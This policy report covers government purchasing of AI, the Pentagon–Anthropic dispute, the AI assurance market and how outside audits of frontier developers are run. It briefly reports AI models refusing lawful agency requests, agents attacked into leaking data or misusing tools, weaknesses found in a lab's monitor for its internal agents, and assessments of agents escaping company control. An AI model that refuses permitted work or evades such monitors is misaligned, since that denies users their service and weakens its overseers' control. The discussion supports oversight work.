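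The contract should start by listing the permitted uses and any that the supplier forbids. The agency also needs to know how the supplier enforces those limits, because a filter or the model's training can make the model refuse a lawful request, while a limit that exists only on paper can't interrupt the service. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Disability claims often mention drugs and self-harm, so the benefits agency should run a few hundred old claims through the model and count the refusals.

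The contract needs a separate clause on the public's data. A supplier that promises not to train on the claims may still store them, let its staff read them or use them to test new models, so the clause should deal with each of these separately. Breaches are hard to detect from outside, but the agency can add a few invented claimants with unusual details and later test whether the supplier's new models can reproduce those details. If a model can, the supplier has probably broken its promise, but a failure to reproduce them proves very little because models don't memorise everything they train on.

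Before choosing a supplier, the agency should test every bidder's product on the same set of past claims, with the filters and tools the bidder would supply. With only 200 claims, the difference between a 5% and an 8% error rate could easily be due to chance. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that testing typically takes much longer than the Pentagon allowed when it awarded contracts to four AI companies in 2025.

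A supplier can change a model it hosts, or the model's instructions and filters, without changing the product's name. The agency should ask for advance notice of all such changes, perhaps 60 days, and for the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. It can check for unannounced changes by running the same test claims every week and looking for a shift in the error rate that is too large to be chance.

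The logs should record each request and answer, the model version, and anything the model does in other software. They will contain medical details, so the agency should keep them on its own systems. An official can test the logs by submitting ten known claims and checking whether all ten appear in full.

The contract should define an incident and set a deadline for reporting one. It should also require the supplier to report failures at other customers, because the same model may fail in the same way for everyone. The agency can compare the supplier's reports with its own logs and the news. A supplier that reports nothing in a year of heavy use is probably using a very narrow definition of an incident.

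Audit rights should specify which records and staff the agency can see, whether it can send outside specialists, and who pays. They must also cover the model's developer, which may not be the company selling it. *Buy SI*, the General Services Administration's price list for federal buyers, sends agencies that want ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to a reseller. A right to inspect the reseller does little to help an agency check the model, so the contract should require the reseller to get the developer to grant the agency the same right.

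The price after any introductory period is easy to misjudge. Suppliers often charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens, so the agency should measure the cost of a finished summary.

To be able to switch suppliers, the agency needs its instructions, logs and test cases in a form that other software can read, and a right to keep using the service for several months while it moves. Instructions written for one model often work worse with another, so trying a rival's model on the test claims once or twice a year would show how hard a move would be.

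### What the rules already require

American rules cover some of these terms. The White House budget office's memo M-25-22 (2025) tells agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also calls for continued monitoring after the purchase and for protections against dependence on one supplier, such as portable data and transparent prices. Cloud providers must also have or be getting authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal cloud security scheme.

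The memo exempts AI in national security systems, where the Pentagon has its own policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

The European Commission's model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, are more detailed. A public buyer attaches them to its own contract. The full version is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which could include the benefits agency's, and a lighter version covers other systems. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and submit to audits by the buyer. The clauses do not cover price, liability or intellectual property, so the buyer must still negotiate those. They are also voluntary, so an agency with little bargaining power may not get a supplier to accept them.

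### Where bargaining power comes from

Whether a supplier accepts such terms depends mostly on what it would lose if the agency walked away. A large order helps, but perhaps less than officials expect. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic still did not change its terms when it risked losing its agreement.

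Rival suppliers give an agency more bargaining power, provided it has tested at least one of them. Agencies can also buy together. The US General Services Administration (GSA) has opened some of its federal deals to states, cities and tribes.

An agency loses this bargaining power gradually as its software, written instructions and employees' habits come to depend on one model. It can also lose it suddenly if a minister publicly promises a new service by a certain date, because the supplier can find out about the deadline.

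### From one dollar to half price

In August 2025, GSA agreed deals that made three leading AI products almost free for the federal government. GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reported the first. GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. A GSA official later explained that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

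A month before the deals were due to expire, FedScoop found no public plan for replacing them. By late November 2026, GSA listed these prices:

| Product | Price in 2025 | Price in November 2026 | Available until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 a year | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |

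Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $20 of tokens a month at the list price. At half price, the agency pays $1.2 million a year for something that used to cost $1.

GSA did get some useful protection. *GSA Expands OneGov AI Offerings*, GSA's announcement of the new ChatGPT deal, says there is no platform fee and no minimum order, so an agency can stop using the product without a penalty. But even with a fixed discount, the supplier can raise the price agencies pay by raising its list price, unless the contract also caps that.

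GSA estimates that its AI deals saved about $1.4 billion. If GSA calculated the savings from list prices, that figure overstates the benefit, because few agencies would have bought so much at those prices. But the deals gave agencies a cheap way to learn which tools their staff would use. Agencies that spent the year collecting test cases and trying two or three products are now well placed to negotiate, while any that rebuilt their work around a single product must pay the new price or redo that work for another product.

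Very low prices also weaken the buyer's position on every other term. A supplier that earns $1 from a contract loses almost nothing by refusing an audit, except possible future sales. Gemini still costs 47 cents, so agencies have until February to agree on audit rights and a later price with Google and compare Gemini with its rivals.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over permitted uses of Claude after coming to rely on the model. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, partly through other contractors' software. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18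 months of vetting, and then a $200 million agreement.

In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment on its GenAI.mil platform, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said he would otherwise declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

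On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

The department argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If so, the department was right to object, since no commander could rely on that in combat. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations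 when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the appeals court that a government can decline to buy a model it dislikes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

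The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down one of the designations and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Much of her reasoning was technical. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

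On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems, while GSA offers it to other agencies.

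The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand. A limit written only in a contract can't shut down a model in the middle of a mission. Refusals that come from training could disrupt the mission, but any supplier's model may have them, and the department can look for them in its tests before approving a model. The risk of such refusals seems a better reason to test carefully and, if necessary, buy from someone else than to treat one supplier as a potential saboteur.

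Both sides would have done better to settle the question earlier. The department had accepted the two limits before it decided they were unacceptable, and by then Claude was in its classified systems. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite the ban. In September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He called the department's sole reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

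The 2025 agreements paid for prototypes, and the relationship broke down while the two sides were negotiating later amendments. A buyer should therefore agree on terms for the use it eventually wants before it starts a trial. If the department had insisted on "all lawful uses" before the prototype work began, Anthropic would probably have declined, and the department could have started building on other models months earlier.

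The department now has agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified systems, but outsiders can't tell what limits the agreements contain. OpenAI says its contract forbids using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds close to what Anthropic wanted. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, but the government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's documents. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that some pages indicated the department had asked OpenAI for ["minimal refusal rates"]. The department and OpenAI replied that these pages were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had released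 no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse.

### Do buyers use their audit rights?

Very little evidence shows how often public buyers inspect their AI suppliers. The Pentagon tested each Claude model before approving it, but testing a product is different from examining the supplier's records. American officials told GAO that they struggled to work out how to test AI, and they would presumably find an inspection even harder. Khlaaf also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing while buying more AI.

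An older British case is discouraging. In 2013 the Justice Secretary told Parliament that two contractors, G4S and Serco, had charged the government for electronically tagging offenders who were back in prison, had left the country or had died. The overcharging may have gone back to 2005, and officials found it while preparing to retender the contracts. A government would find it much harder to check whether a supplier had trained a model on someone's medical records than to count tags.

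An agency is more likely to use its audit rights if the contract sets a date for the first inspection and the budget includes money for it. Legislators could then ask each department how many inspections it has carried out and what it found.

### Audits or insurance as a condition of sale

Hundreds of agencies would waste effort by each inspecting the same developer, and most couldn't do it well. A government could instead refuse to buy from any frontier developer that lacks a recent outside audit, or insurance against the harm its models cause. FedRAMP similarly lets one agency rely on a cloud security authorisation that another has granted. Six large American companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, so the extra cost to them might be small.

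A government that requires its suppliers to be audited would have to specify what the audit covers, or a company could comply with a cheap review of its paperwork. Buyers should also see the list of unresolved problems, which a certificate would leave out. Small suppliers might struggle to pay for an audit, so the requirement could apply only to frontier developers and to contracts above a certain value.

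Requiring suppliers to carry insurance gives insurers a reason to examine them and charge careful ones less, because insurers lose money when things go wrong. But every policy has a maximum payout, and a serious cyberattack could cost many times more. Some insurers exclude AI harm, so a strict insurance requirement might leave the government with nobody to buy from. Insurance seems better suited to harms that are common and easy to count, such as wrongly refused benefits, while an audit is the more useful condition of purchase for rare disasters.

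A government could also abuse either condition to punish a supplier whose views it dislikes. To make this harder, it should publish the criteria before inviting bids, apply them to every bidder, and hear a company's objections before excluding it.

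## The market for outside AI audits

A government that makes an outside audit a condition of sale needs to know whether anyone can supply one. Many firms sell checks of AI systems, but most of these checks cover a single product or a company's internal routines. Very few of these firms could examine a whole frontier developer.

### What the sellers offer

| Product | Typical buyer | Seller | Time | What the buyer may then claim |
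|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a frontier model | The developer, or a government | Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research | Days to weeks with the model | An outside team tested this version for these abilities, with these results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company that builds or uses AI | Certifiers such as BSI | Two-stage audit; valid for three years | Our AI management system meets the standard |
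| Bias audit | An employer, a lender or their software supplier | Consultancies and testing firms | Depends on how quickly the buyer can supply data | On this data, results differed between these groups by this much |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A company that sells AI agents | The AI Underwriting Company and auditors it approves | 4–10 weeks; valid for a year | This agent met the standard when the auditor examined it |
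| Testing software | Any company that uses AI | Software firms; some tools are free | Continuous | We tested our own system with this tool |

Prices are hard to find. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* and the audit firm Sensiba both advertise AIUC-1 audits without listing a price, so a first-time buyer can't easily tell whether a quote is reasonable.

Only a few specialists test frontier models, and some are non-profits. Large consultancies have begun to enter the market through acquisitions. *Assuring growth*, a think-tank paper (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), notes that Deloitte acquired Gryphon Scientific, which had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on chemical and biological risks. Computing may be a small part of an audit's cost, with the buyer paying mainly for the people who design the test and read the logs. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on AISI's Zero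 Energy range used about $2,000 of computing.

To issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certifier first reviews the documents and design of a company's AI management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. A surveillance audit follows each year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of the company's products. It is also fairly new; ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba.

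A bias audit compares a tool's results for different groups. If a hiring tool passes 100 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women, the pass rates are 25% and 20%, so women pass at 80% of the men's rate. The auditor can report that ratio without knowing whether the tool picks good employees. Public bodies also buy bias audits. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British police had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias. The laboratory subcontracted a private company, so the police relied partly on a firm they had not hired.

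Testing software lets a company repeat its own checks cheaply, and some of it, such as AISI's Inspect, is free. But a company using someone else's software is still testing itself, and the software may be poor. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) cites a World Privacy Forum review in which about 38% of the AI governance tools examined either mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could lead to harm.

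### AIUC-1 and insurance

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including an Anthropic co-founder, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. It has more than 50 requirements on subjects from data privacy to national security.

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes four steps. Sigman works for Schellman, which became the first approved auditor in February 2026.

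1. AIUC and the company look for missing policies and safeguards.
2. The company fills the gaps with AIUC's help.
3. AIUC attacks the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data, invent answers or misuse its tools.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Sigman says getting an AIUC-1 certificate usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says four to ten, and adds that AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep the certificate valid. The repeat tests are an advantage over an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because an agent can change a lot in a year. Another advantage is that testers attack the agent, which Sensiba says involves thousands of hostile prompts. A determined attacker would still be a harder test, since attackers learn from each failure and can keep trying for months.

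The main gap is the certificate's scope. Zeltser, a security specialist, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define an "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to submit and with which tools. A company could certify a simple support chatbot and then advertise the certificate beside a much more powerful product. Buyers should ask which agent, model version and tools the auditor examined, and request the latest quarterly results.

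Sellers may also overstate what a certification shows. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accounting firms, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. A more accurate claim would be that certain agents passed AIUC's tests and Schellman's audit.

AIUC writes the standard, helps companies prepare for the technical tests, runs those tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites a critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money whenever a certified agent caused an insured loss.

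The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Its policies cover up to $50 million and are backed by other insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If those insurers would pay most of a large claim, they have a stronger reason than AIUC to make sure the tests are strict. Insurers also lose money only when harm leads to a claim, which may not happen if, for example, an agent gives thousands of customers slightly bad advice without anyone noticing.

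AIUC's competitors include Armilla AI, which sells up to $25 million of cover through the Lloyd's of London market and includes a certification of the AI system with each policy. Specialist insurers have an opportunity because bigger insurers are pulling back. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. But the specialists' policies are small for a frontier developer. Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, 30 times AIUC's maximum cover.

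### How big is the market?

The usual British figures, 524 firms and £1.01 billion, come from a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for DSIT. The £1.01 billion is gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on supplies and outside services. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) reported it as revenue, which is normally higher than gross value added.

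The study defines the market broadly. Of the 524 firms, 225 are AI developers and 33 are companies that adopted AI and check it in-house, so nearly half build or use AI themselves. Another 182 are diversified firms. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and they account for £360 million of the total. But the count leaves out non-profits and universities, which do some of the most important work on frontier models.

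Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, which works out at about 18.5% a year. Ten months after DSIT published this estimate, the UK government's roadmap raised the possible total for 2035 to £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The roadmap makes this conditional on removing barriers to AI adoption, but doesn't show the calculation.

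Cavanaugh and Camilleri give 2030 as the year for the higher projection of "nearly £20 billion", but the roadmap gives 2035. They may have confused it with the 2030 estimate in the Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*, a press release for the paper by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways. That £18 billion is revenue, and it assumes that British firms win 8.5% of a $276 billion world market, roughly their share of the cybersecurity market.

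The $276 billion comes from a model by Juniper Ventures, in which the market grows from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling every year on average. Juniper's category, "AI assurance technology", includes tamper-proof cases for chips, watermarks for AI-generated images and research on making models follow their developers' goals, none of which most people would call an audit. Juniper also invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, a certifier that has put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund. The forecast could still be right, but Juniper raises money to invest in this market and benefits if investors expect it to be large.

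The British and global figures aren't comparable because the two studies counted different things. At an exchange rate of about $1.30 to the pound, Britain's £1.01 billion in 2024 is $1.3 billion, which is about four-fifths of Juniper's estimate for the entire world a year earlier and too large to be Britain's real share of the world's AI assurance.

Forecasts for software alone differ almost as much. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts spending of $492 million in 2026 and just over $1 billion by 2030. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts $15.8 billion by 2030. Forrester's growth rate implies about $5.5 billion in 2026, about 11 times Gartner's figure for that year. Gartner (2026) also forecasts spending of $4.8 billion in 2027, but that is for protecting AI systems from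 attack.

| Estimate | Origin | What it counts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.01 billion, UK, 2024 | Frontier Economics | Assurance by specialists, developers, other firms and in-house teams | Value added |
| £6.53 billion, UK, 2035 | Frontier Economics | The same, at past growth rates | Value added |
| £18.8 billion, UK, 2035 | UK government | The same, if barriers to AI adoption fall | Value added |
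| £18 billion, UK, 2030 | Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways | 8.5% of Juniper's world market | Revenue |
| $276 billion, world, 2030 | Juniper Ventures | Software, hardware and services that reduce AI risks | Sales |
| Over $1 billion, world, 2030 | Gartner | AI governance platforms | Spending |
| $15.8 billion, world, 2030 | Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | Spending |

A government that wants to require audits of frontier developers would learn more by counting the teams that have done such audits and asking each how many more it could do in a year.

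### Why companies buy

Law creates the most dependable demand for audits, since a company can't drop a legal duty when money is tight. Laws can also create demand in other countries. DSIT cites a study in which British customers looked to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when they shopped for assurance. Uncertainty about Britain's future rules reduces demand, because a company may put off buying an audit that a new law could make obsolete.

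Other demand comes from people with money at stake. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors ask for evidence of assurance before they invest, that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and that purchasing teams have begun to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade body whose members include assurance firms, so its account may reflect the customers most interested in assurance. But the account fits AIUC's business, which depends on corporate buyers asking hard questions about AI agents.

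How much outside auditing a government department buys depends on how much it can do itself. Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people from government and industry and found that British security agencies with strong technical teams mostly checked AI in-house. In defence, where skills are scarcer, several interviewees called outside services "critical". One wanted the government to set the criteria, contractors to test against them, and the government to validate the result. That would give assurance firms steady work without leaving the final decision to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly suggest that AISI help write the requirements for checking AI in critical infrastructure, though they accept that this would need a wider mandate.

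A company's motive also affects what it buys. DSIT's research suggests that most buyers want assurance mainly to protect their reputation. In its focus groups, members of the public said they judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands and quality marks. A company concerned mainly with its reputation therefore has an incentive to buy the cheapest quality mark its customers will recognise, even if a better audit would find more problems.

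### What limits supply

An AI auditor may need to understand machine learning, law and the customer's industry, and few people understand all three. Research for the roadmap found that assurance firms train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. A small firm that spends a year training someone may lose them to a developer that pays more.

AI developers have the best information for assessing models, but the public is least likely to believe their conclusions. DSIT suggests that developers may be the largest group of assurance providers partly because they can see how models work, while outsiders must negotiate for access. People in its focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

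Without an agreed standard, two auditors can examine the same hiring tool, choose different measures of fairness and reach opposite conclusions. A customer comparing their quotes can't tell whether the cheaper firm is more efficient or just does less work.

Auditors can face too much liability or too little. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million to examine a developer and misses a weakness that leads to a $1 billion cyberattack. If auditors can be held liable for the full $1 billion, careful firms will refuse the work or demand enormous fees. If they owe nothing, careless firms risk little except their reputation. Capping liability at several times the fee, with no cap for deliberate deception, would keep some pressure on auditors without bankrupting one for an honest mistake.

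### Britain's roadmap after a year

DSIT promised its roadmap by the end of 2024 and published it in September 2025. The roadmap aims to make Britain a leader in selling AI assurance, and to improve quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Its main measures were an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to work towards a recognised profession. DSIT chose to start with the qualifications of individual auditors because it thought the market too immature for schemes that certify methods or accredit firms.

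The consortium launched in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for IT. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need, and list the information customers should give them. By late September, all three were under way, according to techUK's *One year on*.

The fund has also moved slowly. DSIT planned to open the first round in spring 2026. In July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the fund's grants in the future tense, and in September techUK planned to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". A year after the roadmap, there was little sign that the fund had paid for any new methods. The most concrete result was a new Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL, which is meant to help buyers compare assurance firms' claims.

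The sums are also small. Divided equally among the 84 specialised firms, £11 million would give each about £131,000, less than AISI's top advertised salary for one technical specialist. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had proposed £10 million in early grants and another £50 million in prizes and similar payments for firms that solved specific problems. They suggested a £10 million prize for a way to prove facts about a model, such as which safeguards its developer used, without revealing private data. Prizes suit this field because the government pays only if the method works. The two researchers also wanted a three-year plan for compulsory standards, which would probably have created more demand than any grant.

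### Singapore's pilot

Singapore began with practical testing. In February 2025, its AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which pairs assurance firms with organisations that use generative AI applications. The foundation aims to turn what they learn into shared norms for technical testing. The pilot directly addresses the information problem because each tester gets access to a real system whose owner has agreed to cooperate.

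Testing audits first seems better, because people who have watched several go wrong are more likely to draw up the right list of skills or information needs. But volunteers probably share more than a reluctant company would, and a pilot can't show whether they would pay the full price next time. The participants also use AI applications, so their experience is more relevant to checking a customer-service chatbot than to auditing the company that trained the model behind it.

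### Can growth outrun quality?

Governments that promote this industry may end up with many audits that provide little assurance. Even the roadmap describes the quality of what British firms sell as "currently unclear". If customers mostly want a badge, public money and official support could help weak firms grow as easily as good ones, and weak firms can charge less. Zeltser has seen this in cybersecurity, where auditors competed for repeat business by promising audits that were "fast and easy". A target such as £18.8 billion adds to this risk, because bad audits count towards it just as good ones do.

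Supporters can reply that firms learn to audit by doing audits, and that they need customers before they can hire specialists or build better tests. They can also argue that if governments wait for perfect standards, developers will go on checking themselves. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly, but they also call for high standards so that auditing does not become "a checkbox exercise".

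The reply is convincing about Britain's actual spending, which is too small to inflate a £1 billion market and goes largely on skills, measurement and new methods, but less so about the sales forecasts that ministers use to justify the policy. The government could use part of the £11 million to test how good the firms are, by giving several of them the same hiring tool with ten planted faults and publishing how many each one found. A firm that found nine could justify a higher price, and buyers would have better evidence of quality than a badge.

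## How an outside audit of a whole AI company is done

Most commercial AI checks cover a single product. An audit of a frontier developer also has to examine how the company uses, protects and makes decisions about its models, because a model that tests well may still be dangerous if the company does these badly.

### Why testing one model is not enough

Suppose a government team confirms, shortly before release, that a model with its safeguards on cannot give a novice real help with a cyberattack. That result doesn't cover models that only the company's own staff can use. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software. If an unreleased model put security flaws into that code, the flaws could harm customers who had never used the model.

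Poor security can also make the team's result worthless. Someone who stole the weights could train away the model's refusals and run it without filters, and the team would learn little about what that person could do by testing the protected version.

Safeguards can also fail without a theft. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It then revised an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A team that tests a model once, while the filters are working, can't find a gap that opens later. An auditor who regularly compares the live filters with the company's written plans is more likely to find it.

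A company can also test its models well and ignore the results. An auditor can read the launch records to find out whether a bad result has ever delayed a release, which testing a model won't show. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one part of it an "abstraction error". They want auditors to examine a developer's software, computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

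### From scope to expiry

The first step in an audit is to set its scope, which is what the auditor will examine and over what period. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk that audits should together cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. A single audit may cover only one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape the company's control, and gave exact dates for the assessment. Auditors should be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. If an auditor hired to check for misuse learns that 40 former employees can still copy the weights, the contract should allow the auditor to report it.

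The auditor and the company then agree on criteria, which can come from the company's own safety policy, from regulations or from good practice in the industry. The company's own policy is the easiest to apply because the company has already accepted it, but a company with a weak policy can pass easily. The criteria also have to be precise. A criterion like "no real help to a novice" needs a number, such as a maximum rise in a novice's chance of success, and the auditor should get that number before seeing any results.

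Access terms settle which systems, records and staff the auditor can see, and what the auditor may publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, although the auditor must then trust the summary. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and the use of internal tools in October 2026, but kept the power to require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access".

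The terms must also cover the auditor's security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. An auditor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so a developer can reasonably ask to inspect the auditor's defences before sharing anything.

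The auditor then gathers evidence from tests, records and interviews, and compares them. If a manager says that any engineer can delay a launch, for example, the auditor can ask several engineers separately whether anyone has done so, then look for the delay in the launch records. The auditor should choose which records to read, because the company could choose only records that show no problems. If a company made 200 changes to its safeguards and skipped the required approval for 20 of them, an auditor who reads 20 changes at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the unapproved changes.

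Staff surveys are weaker evidence than they look. METR (2026) reviewed a part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, broad questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high. Auditors need to be able to report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right, or the company will get the benefit of the doubt.

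Findings should also record what the company has fixed and who confirmed it. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers should therefore treat those weaknesses as only probably fixed.

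The company next gets a draft so that it can correct factual errors and point out secrets. It should not be able to soften the auditor's judgments, for example by changing "serious" to "minor". The easiest way to prevent this is to publish what changed. Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 after METR reviewed the first version. METR (2026) published a separate review of each version, with an appendix on the differences between the two reviews, so readers could see which of METR's criticisms the revision addressed.

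The final report should follow a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full text to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version.

An audit's conclusion should also expire when the assumptions behind it stop being true. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want it to lapse automatically. An auditor of the hacking claim might write that the conclusion holds until the company retrains the model, changes its filters or gives customers new tools. Some things, such as who can veto a launch, change slowly enough for an annual check. Others need a new review after each major release or serious incident, and software can monitor the filters and settings continuously.

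### Four levels of assurance

Audits that follow these stages can still deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a short audit of one system to continuous checking that can withstand deception.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
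| AAL-1 | A limited period | One or more systems, with some non-public information | Much of what the company says | Mostly whether claims about a particular system hold up |
| AAL-2 | Longer, because there is more to examine | More non-public information about the systems and the company | Less of what the company says | Whether the company as a whole manages its main risks as it claims |
| AAL-3 | Longer again, with repeated checks | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Little | The same, with much more confidence, though a skilled deception could still succeed |
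| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, with ways to detect anything the company hides | Almost nothing | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

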